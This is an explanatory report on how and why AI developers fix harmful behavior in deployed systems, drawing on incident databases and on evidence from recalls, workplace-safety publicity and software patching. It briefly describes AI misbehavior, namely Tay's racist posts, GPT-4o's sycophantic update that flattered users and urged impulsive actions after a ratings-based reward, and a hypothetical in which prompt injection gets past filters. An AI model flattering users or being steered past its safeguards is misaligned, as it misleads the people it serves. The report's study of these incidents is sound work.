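# What makes AI developers fix harmful behavior in deployed systems

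## What counts as fixing a deployed AI system?

An AI system is deployed once people outside the team that built it can use it. Examples include a chatbot on a website, an image generator inside a social network, and a model that other companies access through a programming interface (API) and build into their own products. The developer builds the system and the deployer offers it to users, though for the large chatbots one company usually does both. Deployed behavior is what the system does when people use it, which can differ a lot from what the developer saw in testing. An AI incident is an event in which the system allegedly caused or nearly caused harm.

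Developers have responded to some incidents within hours, to others after years, and to some not at all. A fix, or remediation, is a change to the deployed system, or to who can use it and how, that reduces a harm the system has been causing. A one-line edit to a chatbot's instructions can count as a fix, as can a newly trained model, but an apology or a promise does not.

Many different changes can count as a fix because a chatbot's behavior has more than one source. Training sets the model's weights, which *Beyond the Binary* (2026), a report on openly released models, describes as the numerical parameters that define how a model behaves. The developer adds a system prompt, a standing set of instructions that the model receives along with whatever the user types, and often filters that check what goes in or comes out. The product built around the model also has accounts, prices, age limits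 and feature switches. A developer can change any of these. Changes to the weights tend to take longer than the others, but they may alter the model's behavior more deeply.

### From deleting a post to withdrawing the product

*Deployment corrections* (O'Brien, Ee and Williams, 2023), an early catalogue of the options from the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, sorts them into five groups: restrictions on particular users, limits on how often anyone can use the model, restrictions on capabilities or features, restrictions on use cases, and shutdown. The paper doesn't give times or prices for them. Timings therefore have to come from individual incidents, and for some options only a rough estimate is available.

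A company's quickest response is to delete what the system has already produced. In March 2016 Microsoft put a chatbot, Tay, on Twitter, where users soon got it to post racist abuse. Business Insider's *Microsoft is deleting its AI chatbot's incredibly racist tweets* reported that the company began removing the posts within a day. One Twitter user, quoted by The Next Web, objected, "Deleting tweets doesn't unmake Tay a racist." Deletion takes little more than staff time, but it leaves the system able to produce the same thing again and does nothing about screenshots.

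Developers can edit a system prompt within hours, which makes it a natural first response to harmful behavior. But the edit doesn't change the model's weights, so the tendency learned in training remains, and the new instructions have to counteract it. In April 2025, OpenAI released a sycophantic update to GPT-4o, then a main model in ChatGPT, that flattered users, validated their doubts and urged impulsive actions. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the update reached all users on Friday, April 25, the company saw by Sunday that something was wrong, and staff changed the system prompt late that night. OpenAI claimed only that this change mitigated much of the damage.

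A filter is a separate program that blocks certain requests or answers. A list of forbidden words might take an afternoon to write, but a classifier trained to distinguish a medical question from a request for a weapon probably takes weeks, and it uses computing power on every message it checks. Filters also block some harmless requests, which users complain about. The model behind the filter can still produce the harmful output, so the fix lasts only until someone finds a way around the filter. O'Brien and colleagues describe a hypothetical case in which attackers get around a company's filters using prompt injection (text that tricks a model into ignoring its instructions). The company can't fix the weaknesses as fast as attackers find them, and it eventually withdraws the model.

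Limiting access changes who can reach the harmful behavior but not the behavior itself. A company can ban individual accounts in minutes. It can also cap requests per hour or close a function to minors, non-paying users or a whole country, probably within hours or days if its account system already supports this. *When AI Fails, What's Next?* (Popchanovska, Gjorgjevikj and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of OpenAI blocking ChatGPT in Italy in 2023 after an order from the national data protection authority. The cost varies more than for any other option. Blocking a country means giving up a market, and an age limit requires a way to check ages. A paywall may cost the company nothing or even earn money, but the harmful function stays open to anyone who pays.

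Switching off a feature goes further, because it removes the function for everybody. Google did this in February 2024, when it paused its Gemini chatbot's generation of images of people. *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China* (2025) cites the pause as an example of a company restricting a model after a comparatively minor incident. Switching off a feature can be done within hours if engineers built it with its own switch. The company loses whatever the feature was bringing in, including from harmless uses. The fault also remains in the model, so the company still has to decide what to change before it restores the feature.

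Rolling back means replacing the current model with an earlier version. OpenAI started rolling back GPT-4o on the Monday after the prompt edit and took about 24 hours, because it wanted to keep the service stable during the switch. Engineers use rollbacks routinely. *An Empirical Study of Production Incidents in Generative AI Cloud Services* (2025) reports that they make up 15.2% of mitigations, though it covers technical failures, such as an API returning errors, and contains little on harmful answers. A rollback also removes the update's improvements, and it can help only if the earlier version lacked the fault, so it can't fix a harm that has been present since launch.

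Retraining is the option that can change the model's tendencies themselves. Few companies publish how long it takes. OpenAI said it had released five major updates to GPT-4o in about a year, or roughly one every ten weeks, though a single repair could be faster. Each update included new post-training, the stage in which a developer shows a finished base model examples of good answers and then rewards it for better ones. The company has to pay for computing power, specialist staff and a new round of tests. It also risks introducing new problems, since the sycophancy itself came from such an update. OpenAI's early assessment was that several changes had combined badly, including a new reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, which weakened the main reward that had been keeping flattery in check. O'Brien and colleagues also point out that training on human feedback steers a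 model away from dangerous outputs without removing the underlying capability.

Withdrawing the product is the last resort because it can be so disruptive. It can be done very quickly. Microsoft took Tay down 16 hours after launch, and Meta withdrew Galactica, a language model for scientific text that made things up, after three days. Neither had been around long enough for other businesses to depend on it. Shutting down a model that thousands of companies have built into their software breaks their applications and sends them to competitors, and in some industries people could get hurt. Withdrawal stops the harm at the source if the company still controls every copy.

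### Why nobody can recall released weights

Every option beyond deleting old outputs works only if the model runs on computers the developer controls, or at least if the developer decides who gets access. Some developers instead publish the model's weights as a file that anyone can download. *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management* (2026) explains that users can then copy the model, modify it, run it on their own machines and pass it on, all without the developer being able to see it. The developer can publish a corrected version and ask hosting sites to take down the old one, but no one who already has the file needs to switch. The developer can't enforce filters or system prompts either, because whoever runs a copy decides whether to use them.

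For this reason, *Deployment corrections* excludes open models and calls restrictions on them "largely unenforceable." A stolen or leaked model raises the same problem. The problem matters more as open models improve. The research institute Epoch AI has estimated that they trail the best closed models by six months to a year.

### Why a developer might leave the harm alone

A large company could use most of these options on any given day, so technical difficulty often doesn't explain a delay. O'Brien and colleagues give several other reasons. A correction that breaks customers' applications damages the developer's reputation. Revenue stops during an outage, and some customers never return. The developer may also face legal exposure if its contracts did not reserve a right to restrict the model. Competition makes all of this worse, because a cautious firm takes these losses while a less cautious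 rival keeps selling, and because an open model may soon offer the same dangerous capability anyway. O'Brien and colleagues also expect the problem to grow as more users depend on each model.

These arguments are about incentives, and the paper does not measure how strong each incentive is. Its evidence is mostly analogies with cybersecurity and three invented scenarios. It focuses on catastrophes, such as a model helping to design a pathogen, while the typical incident is much smaller. The reasoning still applies to smaller harms, perhaps more strongly, because a company has less reason to accept an outage to stop an embarrassing chatbot than to prevent a pandemic.

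The paper recommends that developers prepare for incidents by deciding in advance what will trigger a correction and who may order one, writing the right to restrict access into their contracts, and arranging fallback systems for customers who cannot do without the model. For the response to an incident, it distinguishes containment, such as disabling the account of a user who is designing a pathogen, from remediation, a term it uses more narrowly than usual to mean fixes such as changing the model so that it no longer helps with such designs. Containment can take minutes, but remediation may require long experiments, partly to make sure that the change has not caused a new fault.

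Later work has mostly built on this scheme. *Adapting cybersecurity frameworks to manage frontier AI risks* (2024) includes the same five groups of measures in a broader, layered defense. *Open Problems in Technical AI Governance* (2024) calls for more technical research on them and adds a drawback that the original had not stressed, which is that every change to a model makes it harder for researchers to repeat earlier experiments on it. *AI Security Priorities* (2026) finds that existing incident response models do not fit advanced AI, and calls for tested playbooks on questions such as when to revoke access or roll back a version. On company practice, Popchanovska and colleagues found restrictions on a system or its use in roughly a fifth to a quarter of the incident records they classified, though press reports of a restriction do not establish that it worked.

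### The pressures

If fixing a harmful behavior costs money, a developer needs some pressure to do it, meaning anything that makes leaving the behavior alone worse for the company than paying for the fix. Publicity threatens the company's reputation and alerts others who might act. Authorities can send letters that ask for a change and hint at consequences, or issue orders that penalize refusal. Lawsuits can lead to damages and make internal documents public. Gatekeepers are firms that can cut a product off from its users or its revenue. App stores can block new downloads, payment firms can stop processing subscriptions, and a model supplier can cut off a deployer that rents its model. Advertisers can stop spending on the platform where the system runs. Inside the company, safety staff can object, delay a release, or resign and say why.

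Several of these often arrive in the same week. Attribution means working out which of them, if any, caused a fix, and it depends on getting the order of events right.

### Four dates, and the case of Tay

This report uses four dates to describe an incident. The first is the public date, when someone first credibly reported the harm in public, and delays are counted from it unless stated otherwise. The second is the day a given pressure began. The third is the date of the first action, which is the company's first change to the product; statements do not count. The fourth is the date of the effective fix, which is the change after which independent tests or data show that the harm has largely stopped. Ideally, this evidence includes a retest, in which an outsider repeats the test that revealed the harm. The first action and the effective fix can be the same change but often are not, and whether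 a fix lasts is a separate question.

Whether and when Microsoft fixed its chatbot Tay depends on what counts as a fix. Microsoft launched the bot on Wednesday, March 23, 2016, as an experiment in learning from conversation, aimed at 18-to-24-year-olds. Within hours it was denying the Holocaust and praising Hitler. Microsoft began deleting posts the same day and shut the bot down at about midnight, according to Know Your Meme, an internet culture site and not the strongest source. The bot had already gone quiet when Ingram (2016) described the offensive posts in *Fortune* late on Thursday morning. Microsoft then apologized in *Learning from Tay's introduction* (2016).

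A week after Tay's launch, Microsoft accidentally put the bot back online during testing, according to *Microsoft's Tay 'AI' Bot Returns, Disastrously* (Meyer, 2016). Tay posted about smoking drugs in front of the police, then got stuck in a loop and flooded the feeds of more than 200,000 followers with the same sentence several times a second. It then stopped, and its profile became private.

| Clock starts | Clock stops | Delay |
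|---|---|---|
| Launch, March 23 | Shutdown, about midnight | 16 hours |
| Press reports, March 24 | Shutdown, about midnight | None; the bot was already silent |
| Press reports, March 24 | Profile private, March 30 | 6 days |
| Launch, March 23 | Profile private, March 30 | 7 days |

The familiar figure of 16 hours for Microsoft's response to Tay is measured from the chatbot's launch, so it includes any time before something went wrong. Measuring from the press reports makes Microsoft look faster than it was, because anyone on Twitter could already see the posts on Wednesday. It is also debatable which action counts as the first fix. If removing a post changes the product, the first fix was deleting the posts. Otherwise, it was probably the shutdown.

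It is harder to settle when the fix was complete. The racist posts did not return on March 30, so one could fairly date the effective fix to the first shutdown. But after that shutdown a single mistake could still make the bot public again, and nobody outside Microsoft could retest it once the account was private. The evidence that the harm stopped is that Microsoft never relaunched Tay.

The timing cannot show whether Microsoft was reacting to its critics or to its bot's offensive posts. Criticism on Twitter built up during the same hours as the posts, and Microsoft's staff could read the posts as soon as anyone else could.

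## What do incident databases show about how companies respond?

Tay is only one case, and we can conclude little from its timing. Comparing hundreds of cases would better show what companies usually do after an incident. Two studies have tried this using three collections: the AI Incident Database, the AIAAIC Repository (AI, Algorithmic and Automation Incidents and Controversies), and the AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor of the OECD, an intergovernmental organization of mostly wealthy countries.

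### How an incident gets into a database

AI incident databases rely on the press because AI companies mostly have no duty to report incidents, apart from recent laws covering the most serious ones. US airlines, by contrast, must report accidents to a federal regulator. Sean McGregor, an engineer, started the AI Incident Database in late 2018 and modeled it on aviation's accident records, according to McGregor's *Notes for the Growing AI Safety Ecosystem* (2026). According to the database's *Initial Collection Methodology*, a research assistant started with links that others had gathered, searched Google for related terms, and read the promising results on the first three pages. According to the same page, the entries should be treated as representative of "public incidents" and not of everything that has gone wrong. Today anyone can submit a news report, and human editors review it and file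 it with other reports of the same event. The collection had reached 6,173 reports by May 2026, when McGregor presented *The Next 6,173 AI Incident Reports* at a US government workshop.

AIAAIC also accepts submissions from the public. *Open Problems in AI Incident Governance* (Sidhu, Scholefield and colleagues, 2026), a survey of incident definitions and reporting schemes, notes that AIAAIC only counts an event as an incident if it "becomes public". The data therefore leaves out faults that a company fixes before anyone outside notices, even though such fixes may be the best response.

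The OECD's *Overview and methodology of the AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor* describes an automated system. A commercial news service processes more than 150,000 articles a day and groups them by event. Language models then discard events unrelated to AI harm and sort the rest into incidents and hazards, which are events that could plausibly lead to an incident. By the OECD's figures, 10 to 30 of about 1,000 AI-related events a day remain. Another model writes the summary from three leading articles when the entry is created. The system adds articles to an entry for four days, and later coverage will probably end up as a separate event, so the original entry won't mention that a company repaired its chatbot on the tenth day.

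The AI Incident Database's current editing guide warns editors not to mistake a later lawsuit, correction or response for a new event. Editors may add notes on later developments, but they don't have to.

### Five official responses

In *Introducing AI Incident Responses*, the AI Incident Database also invited companies to submit their side of an incident and offered public credit in return. According to its *Defining an "AI Incident Response"*, a response should explain what happened, why, and what the company has done or will do about it. One of the examples given is from Knightscope, whose security robot collided with a 16-month-old boy in a California shopping center in 2016. The company apologized and described the robot's sensors and record, but gave few details about preventing another collision.

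The database's editors began tagging responses in 2023. Richards, Benn and Zilka (2025) examined these responses in *From Incidents to Insights*. They downloaded the database in March 2025, when it held 962 incidents and 4,743 reports, and sorted the incidents by who built the system, who deployed it and who was harmed. Editors had tagged 163 reports as responses, covering 48 incidents. The researchers analyzed all 638 reports about those incidents, then compared similar incidents that had and had not drawn a response.

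A study of one incident database found that 97% of the reports tagged as responses did not meet the database's own definition of a response. Some recorded the reactions of other people, such as victims, parents and legislators. Others contained a remark that a journalist or regulator had obtained from the company, often blaming somebody else. Only five were official responses that the developer or deployer had volunteered. The study gives the total number of tagged reports as 64 in one place and 163 in another, but 163 must be right because five is 3.1% of 163, which fits the 97%, and 7.8% of 64.

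The five include Microsoft's apology for Tay and a Google statement about Gemini's inaccurate historical images. Richards and colleagues found that in these responses the companies said they intended to learn, but not what they were learning or would do differently.

Companies can fix a product without saying anything publicly, so a lack of public responses doesn't show that they rarely act. Richards and colleagues describe a blog post as Microsoft's only response to Tay, although Microsoft had also taken the bot offline. They were studying public accountability, for which the explanation matters more than the shutdown. According to McGregor, a company might prefer to say nothing because people suing it could obtain a frank written account of a harm and use it in court. Many companies collect bug reports and user complaints, which serve some of the same purposes, but keep them private.

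### Who gets a response

Richards and colleagues conclude that having an identifiable developer does not make a response more likely. One known organization had both built and deployed the system in 45% of all incidents, but in only 33% of those with a response. The developer and deployer were both unknown in 9.4% of all incidents and 29% of those with a response.

We can learn little about companies from these figures. A third of 48 incidents is 16, compared with an expected 22 or so, and chance alone could produce a gap of that size. The surplus among anonymous incidents is larger, but those incidents had no known developer who could have responded. Four-fifths of them involved deepfakes, and the responses that editors tagged were the public's reactions.

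The researchers also report tentative evidence that companies respond more strongly when their systems harm organizations than when they harm individual users. Microsoft published a blog post after Tay abused its users, but opened an official investigation within a month after another of its systems harmed an organization. This compares only two incidents, involving different products, and an investigation isn't a fix. In seven incidents with responses, users were harmed by a system that the same company had built and deployed. Authorities held the company to account under existing law in three of them. The researchers consider most of the other responses insubstantial, giving examples that range from a statement of acknowledgment to temporarily disabling a feature. But disabling a feature reduces the harm while the feature is off, which makes it a better remedy than an investigation that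 leads to no changes.

The paper's main case of public outcry is a high school in Westfield, New Jersey, where fake nude images of female students circulated in 2023. The incident has 21 tagged responses. A parent wrote to other parents, the school promised to educate students, the police investigated without recovering any images, the state committed to drafting a law, and two members of Congress reintroduced a bill. The outcry clearly led people to act, but no AI company appears in the sequence.

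Outcry does not follow the severity of the harm either. Richards and colleagues found only one response among incidents in which government use of AI had harmed the public, although some of these involved wrongful arrests. The number of reports attached to an incident is also a poor measure of attention. Richards and colleagues heard from one prolific submitter who stopped looking for articles when new ones added nothing or time ran out.

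### What 9,705 articles report

Popchanovska and colleagues worked on a much larger scale, with 7,027 entries from the OECD's monitor, 1,478 from AIAAIC and 1,200 from the AI Incident Database. They represented each entry by a single news article, generally the first one linked to it. A language model, GPT-5-mini, read each article and listed every step that anyone had taken after the incident, including apologies and announced plans. It found at least one step in 6,902 articles. A formatting fault removed nine of these, leaving 6,893 for the next stage.

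The same model then sorted each article's list of steps into 32 types of response, with at most five labels per article. The researchers took 23 types from an MIT catalogue of AI safeguards and the other nine from the incident articles. The catalogue came from published frameworks and described what organizations ought to do, so it had no separate categories for lawsuits, compensation or denial.

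They checked the two stages separately. For the first stage, another language model compared 375 extracted statements with the original articles and judged 86.7% of them faithful. Most of the errors were missing hedges or attributions, which can turn "the company says it removed the feature" into "the company removed the feature". For the second stage, two people labeled 300 of the lists without seeing the model's choices. Agreement, measured as the number of labels both sides chose divided by the number either chose, was 0.66 between the two people, and 0.76 and 0.81 between the model and each of them. So the model sorts about as consistently as people do. But the people and the model all worked from the extracted lists and the names of the types, without definitions, so they could have agreed on a wrong label.

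Some labels are wrong or missing. One record concerns a Norwegian man whom ChatGPT falsely accused of killing two of his sons. It has a label for a product restriction, but the restriction in the article was Apple's suspension of an unrelated news summary tool. Two records on the technology site CNET have no restriction label, even though CNET's owner paused the site's error-ridden AI-written articles.

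The table gives the lowest and highest share of records with each kind of response across the three databases.

| Kind of response | Share of records | What it includes |
|---|---|---|
| Legal and regulatory action | 33.5–44.6% | Lawsuits, prosecutions, official inquiries, orders, fines |
| Investigation of the incident | 30.1–42.8% | Internal reviews, analysis of causes |
| Restriction of the product or its use | 19.5–25.2% | Disabled features, withdrawals, blocked regions |
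| Financial and market measures | 12.6–15.8% | Compensation, settlements, removal from app stores, halted sales |
| Denial or avoidance | 3.3–4.4% | Rejecting responsibility, refusing to act |

The denial label appears on 288 records, or 4.2% of the total, which is more informative than its 1.2% share of the 23,994 labels. Popchanovska and colleagues think the 4.2% is too low, because a company that stays silent rarely gives a reporter anything to write about. The label can also overcount denial, since one of the 288 records describes a company executive who told a protester, "I heard your protest, thank you."

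### Why the counts cannot rank pressures

The table mixes pressures on companies, such as lawsuits, with fixes that companies make, such as disabling a feature. Popchanovska and colleagues count both as responses, which suits their purpose of describing every reported reaction to an incident, effective or not. Legal action ranks first in the table, but that doesn't show that courts and regulators are what makes companies act.

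Even with the pressures and fixes separated, the counts would mislead, because the press covers some kinds of event far more than others. Suppose, with invented numbers, that 100 incidents lead to 60 quiet repairs and 20 lawsuits. If reporters cover one repair in ten and nine lawsuits in ten, a database will show 6 repairs and 18 lawsuits. Repairs will look a third as common as lawsuits when they were actually three times as common. The counts can't be corrected for this because nobody knows the real reporting rates.

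The first article about an incident can report an apology or a promised review, but it is published too early to report a repair that took three months or whether the company kept its promise. Air Canada said it would update a chatbot that had misinformed a passenger about refunds, but the records don't show that it did. CNET told its staff in January 2023 that it would stop using AI to write articles, but by February it was reportedly preparing to start again.

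The databases also lack the dates needed to put events in order. The AI Incident Database lists dates for each incident and its reports, but not for a fix. If a record has labels for both a regulator's order and a product restriction, readers can't tell from the labels which came first, let alone whether one caused the other.

Larger collections of the same kind will not solve this. OECD's *Trends in AI incidents and hazards reported by the media* sorts press coverage into 14 themes and finds that the share of attention grew for some, shrank for others and fluctuated for the rest. When reporters lose interest in a kind of harm, its later fixes go unreported too. The MIT AI Risk Initiative's *AI Incident Tracker* uses a language model to classify 1,600 incidents by cause and severity, but it relies on the AI Incident Database's reports and so has the same gaps.

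### What a database would need to record

Measuring time to fix requires a start date and an end date, and both can be hard to determine. *Lessons for Editors of AI Incidents from the AI Incident Database* (Paeth, Atherton and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of the Dutch childcare benefits scandal, in which a discriminatory algorithm contributed to false fraud accusations against families. It is unclear when the faulty parts of the algorithm came into use. The end of the harm is also hard to date, because many children had gone into foster care and switching off the software would not have returned them to their families.

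Sidhu and colleagues found the same ambiguity in a European Commission reporting template, which has a field for an "end date" but doesn't specify whether that means when the system was repaired or when the harm ended. Their own template records the day the system returned to normal functioning. It also lets reporters mark each date as known, estimated or unknown, and it links first reports to later ones. These are clear improvements, though "normal functioning" fits an outage better than a chatbot that was harmful from launch.

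A database built to compare pressures would need at least these fields:

| Field | Why it matters |
|---|---|
| Public date, with the earliest credible source | Starts the clock at the same point for every incident |
| Date, source and demand of each pressure | Shows what came before the fix, and what the company was asked to change |
| Date and type of the first action | Separates a prompt edit from a withdrawal, and either from a promise |
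| Users, countries and versions covered | Shows whether the harm continued elsewhere |
| Date and result of each retest | Supports the date of the effective fix |
| Date of any recurrence | Shows whether the fix lasted |
| Date of the last check, if the harm continues | Keeps unfixed incidents in the count |

The last field is easy to overlook. If companies fix five of ten incidents in ten days each and leave the other five alone for a year, the average over the fixed cases is ten days, which makes the companies look prompt even though half the harms are still going on. Statisticians have standard methods for including unresolved cases, but these methods require data on how long each case has been observed.

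Companies could supply several of these dates from their own change logs. McGregor recommends that they collect incidents internally and have their lawyers turn them into engineering requirements without adding to their liability. That might well make products safer, but it would not make the dates public, so outsiders would still have to reconstruct them one incident at a time from news reports, official documents and their own tests of the product.

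## What does research on other industries say makes companies correct a harm?

AI incident records mostly lack the dates needed to compare how different pressures affect companies, but some other industries have kept such dates for decades. US safety inspectors log every violation they find, carmakers must explain the history of each recall, and security researchers record when they report a flaw to a company. Economists and sociologists have used records like these to measure how companies respond to publicity, deadlines and the threat of losing business. A simple model of the company's choice makes their findings easier to compare.

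### What one more day of delay costs

Imagine a company that knows its product is causing harm and knows how to repair it. Each morning it can make the repair or leave it until tomorrow. If it cares only about money, it will fix the product today when

*penalties + lost customers + risk of being cut off > revenue from the behavior + saving from postponing the repair*

Each term covers one extra day. The penalties are the expected fines and damages that day adds. The risk of being cut off is the chance that the extra day leads a gatekeeper, such as an app store, to act, multiplied by what the company would then lose. The saving is a day's interest on the cost of the repair, plus a day of the repair's running costs. The model is only an illustration, and all the amounts below are invented.

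Suppose a filter costs $50,000 to build and $500 a day to run. If the company could earn 20% a year on its money elsewhere, waiting a day to install the filter saves about $530. But if the unfiltered answers drive away 20 subscribers a day, each worth $100 in future profit, waiting a day also costs the company $2,000, so it installs the filter.

Suppose an image feature brings in $200,000 a day, all of it from the harmful behavior. The repair costs $1 million, so postponing it for a day saves about $550. The company loses $30,000 a day from customers who leave in disgust. Its lawyers also estimate a one-in-five chance of a $50 million fine, payable in three years, if the behavior continues for a year. Spread over that year, the fine is $137,000 a day, which falls to $27,400 when weighted by its probability and to about $15,900 when discounted over three years at 20% a year. The company delays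 the repair because each day of waiting brings in more than $200,000 and costs less than $46,000.

Then an app store announces that it will remove the app tomorrow unless the company removes the feature. If the store does so, the company expects to lose $1 million before the app can return.

| Per day of waiting | Filter | Paid feature | Paid feature, removal due tomorrow |
|---|---|---|---|
| Expected penalties | $0 | $15,900 | $15,900 |
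| Lost customers | $2,000 | $30,000 | $30,000 |
| Risk of being cut off | $0 | $0 | $1,000,000 |
| **Cost of waiting** | **$2,000** | **$45,900** | **$1,045,900** |
| Revenue from the behavior | $0 | $200,000 | $200,000 |
| Saving from postponing | $530 | $550 | $550 |
| **Gain from waiting** | **$530** | **$200,550** | **$200,550** |
| Decision | Fix today | Wait | Fix today |

The app store threatens a loss one-fiftieth the size of the fine, but that loss adds more than 60 times as much to the cost of waiting another day, because it is certain to come tomorrow if the company waits and the company can avoid all of it by acting today. A fine that stays the same however long the behavior lasts would add nothing to that cost.

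A company that decides to wait faces the same calculation the next day. If the amounts don't change, it can postpone a fix for years without ever deciding to leave the harm in place. General Motors recalled cars with a faulty ignition switch in 2014, but the US government found that the company had known of the defect as early as 2004. *The Recall Decision Exposed* (Astvansh, Ball and Josefy, 2022) quotes the company's chief executive telling Congress, "I cannot tell you why it took so long." General Motors later paid $900 million to settle a criminal charge.

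As her answer illustrates, the model leaves out that real companies may not know the amounts, that the people who know about a harm may have no authority to stop it, and that some managers will fix a dangerous product even at a loss.

### Publicity needs an audience that can act

The best-measured evidence on publicity comes from workplace safety. In 2009 the US Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA) adopted a rule that it would normally send a press release to local newspapers and trade publications when the fines from an inspection exceeded a cutoff, which was $40,000 in most regions. Johnson (2020), in *Regulation by Shaming*, used this cutoff as a natural experiment. A workplace fined $41,000 is probably much like one fined $39,000, but it was more likely to appear in the newspaper. OSHA did not announce the cutoff, so companies had little chance to keep their fines just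 below it.

Johnson looked mainly at inspections over the next three years at other workplaces in the same sector within five kilometers. According to Johnson's appendix, inspectors found 0.40 fewer violations per inspection near workplaces just above the cutoff than near those just below it. But crossing the cutoff raised the chance of a press release by only 24 percentage points, because OSHA's regional offices applied the rule loosely. Dividing 0.40 by 0.24 gives about 1.7 fewer violations per inspection for each press release, a 73% drop from the comparison group's average of 2.3. The margin of error is wide, and the true drop could be as small as a fifth.

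Johnson calculates that OSHA would need 210 extra inspections to improve compliance as much as a single press release did. An earlier draft, Johnson (2017), put the number at 40 or more, counting only workplaces within five kilometers. The later figure seems to include those up to 50 kilometers away, where there was a smaller effect. In the draft, Johnson also found fewer serious accidents nearby, and no effect in other sectors or at made-up cutoffs, which makes the result less likely to be a fluke.

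For AI incidents, the effect of publicity on the company named matters most, but the evidence for that effect is weaker. Later inspections found 1.4 fewer violations at workplaces just above the cutoff than in the comparison group, which had 2.5. However, many of those inspections followed complaints or accidents, and publicity could change how often these happen. Excluding those inspections reduces the difference to 0.6 violations, which could easily be due to chance.

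In counties with strong unions, a press release led to about 1.8 fewer violations per inspection at neighboring workplaces, but it had no measurable effect in counties where unions were weak. These counties probably differ in other ways too, so this comparison is less convincing than the one at the cutoff, but it fits Johnson's explanation that employers feared what their workers would do with the news. Customers can also act on such news. Duke's Sanford School of Public Policy gives the example of Starbucks, which dropped a flavoring manufacturer a week after OSHA publicized its violations.

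*A Political Mediation Model of Corporate Response to Social Movement Activism* (King, 2008) studied boycotts that major US newspapers reported between 1990 and 2005. It found that companies were more likely to concede when a boycott received a lot of media attention, especially if their reputation had recently declined. *The Tactical Disruptiveness of Social Movements* (King, 2011) examined 133 boycotts of 177 firms from the same period. About 25% of the boycotts won a concession, according to Kellogg School's *Boycotts and the bottom line* (2011), and a targeted firm's share price fell by an average of 0.7% for each day of national coverage.

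The boycotts in the 2008 comparison were not randomly assigned more or less coverage, and reporters may prefer boycotts that already look likely to win. The 25% in the 2011 study is also probably too high for boycotts in general, because the sample left out boycotts that the newspapers didn't cover.

Lost sales don't seem to explain the concessions. In Northwestern IPR's *Do Boycotts Work?* (2017), King said that the typical boycott has little effect on revenue, partly because the people who join it often weren't customers anyway. (Advertisers boycotting an online platform have more leverage, because they are its paying customers.) King also suspected that boycotts had become so frequent that a company might do better to wait for attention to move on.

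A company under this kind of pressure can change its conduct or only repair its image, and King's 2011 study describes both reactions. Toyota withdrew an advertisement that Jesse Jackson had called racist and promised to spend more with minority-owned businesses. Burger King, boycotted in 1990 for sponsoring television shows that a Christian group found offensive, bought newspaper advertisements declaring its support for traditional values on television. *Keeping up Appearances* (McDonnell and King, 2013) found in a sample of 221 boycotts that targeted firms made significantly more public claims about their good works.

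### Deadlines for repairing software

Software flaws are a closer match for AI incidents, because the vendor can repair its product without recalling anything. A researcher who finds a security flaw can tell only the vendor or publish it at once, which warns users but helps attackers. *An Empirical Analysis of Software Vendors' Patch Release Behavior* (Arora, Krishnan, Telang and Yang, 2010) compared flaws that had become public with flaws that had not, and estimated that disclosure made a vendor nearly two and a half times as likely to release a patch at any given moment.

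There is some doubt about that result. The Shape of Code blog post *Does public disclosure of vulnerabilities improve vendor response?* (2016) reanalyzed data released by Arora and colleagues on flaws from 2001 to 2003. In the raw data, vendors took longer to patch publicly disclosed flaws. The post suggests that people tended to report the most dangerous flaws privately and that vendors fixed those first. After adjusting for severity and other factors, it concludes that private disclosure made patches 35% slower, or 63% slower in a revised model.

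But the post appears to misinterpret its results. It uses a Cox model, which estimates how quickly an event happens, in this case the release of a patch. A positive coefficient means a faster patch, and the coefficients for private disclosure add up to a positive number. The 35% is therefore a higher rate of patching for flaws that only the vendor knew about, which agrees with the raw data. This result doesn't support the original study, but it can't overturn it either, because the post describes the model's quality as very poor.

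One reason for the confusion may be that vendors can face pressure to fix a flaw even when it is reported privately. CERT, the US coordination center that handled many of these reports, had a policy of publishing flaws after 45 days whether or not a patch was ready, so a vendor that received a private report from CERT already had a deadline. In the model, the vendor has a strong reason to finish the patch before publication and less reason to hurry afterward, because some of the damage to its reputation has already happened.

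Google's Project Zero, a team that looks for flaws in widely used software, normally gives vendors 90 days to fix each flaw it reports. Its *A walk through Project Zero metrics* (2022) covers 376 flaws reported under this deadline from 2019 to 2021. Vendors fixed 93% of them. The average time to a fix was 52 days in 2021, down from about 80 days three years earlier. These figures show that large vendors can usually meet such a deadline. They don't show how much the deadline sped up fixes, because Project Zero had no comparison group of similar flaws without a deadline, and vendors may have become faster at patching anyway.

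### Why recalls come late

Carmakers can start a recall themselves or wait for the regulator to act, and cost seems to affect that choice much as the model predicts. *Who Initiates Recalls and Who Cares?* (Rupp and Taylor, 2002) examined recalls by six large carmakers from 1980 to 1998. It found that manufacturers were more likely to initiate inexpensive recalls, while the government tended to initiate larger recalls and those involving older models or financially weak firms.

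Severe car defects took longer to reach a recall than less severe ones in a study by Eilert and colleagues (2017), which Astvansh and colleagues review. Companies may resist admitting to a serious defect, or serious defects may just be harder to diagnose. The study measured time from the opening of a government investigation, so it left out every recall that a company made without one.

Companies' rankings on recall delay can change greatly depending on when the count starts. Toyota had the shortest average delay in Eilert's data, at 214 days. Astvansh and colleagues studied 2,120 recalls from 2009 to 2018 and counted from the day the manufacturer first became aware of the defect. By that measure, Toyota's average was 429 days, one of the longest. The second measure includes voluntary recalls and the time before any investigation, but it relies on companies to report honestly when they learned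 of the defect.

News coverage appears to prompt some recalls. *The Effects of the News Media on a Firm's Voluntary Product Recalls* (Astvansh, Wang and Shi, 2022) followed 22 carmakers month by month from 2009 to 2020. More news about the safety of a company's cars led to more voluntary recalls, but only for severe defects, and the effect was stronger when the coverage was negative. Because recalls also generate news, the study used a statistical method designed to separate the effect of news on recalls from the effect of recalls on news.

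Fear of publicity can also delay a correction instead of prompting one. *Before It's Too Late*, which combines a mathematical model with data on car recalls, finds that a firm is more inclined to delay a recall when media exposure would hurt its sales more. The two findings are compatible if timing matters. Before a defect is public, a recall would draw attention to it, so the company has a reason to keep quiet. That reason is much weaker once reporters have the story.

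### Escalating from persuasion to loss of licence

The most influential account of how hard regulators should push companies is Ian Ayres and John Braithwaite's *Responsive Regulation* (1992), which describes enforcement as a pyramid. The regulator starts at the base with persuasion, which should resolve most cases. If the company doesn't cooperate, the regulator moves up to a warning letter, then civil penalties, then criminal penalties, and finally suspends or revokes the company's licence to operate. If the company starts to cooperate, the regulator moves back down.

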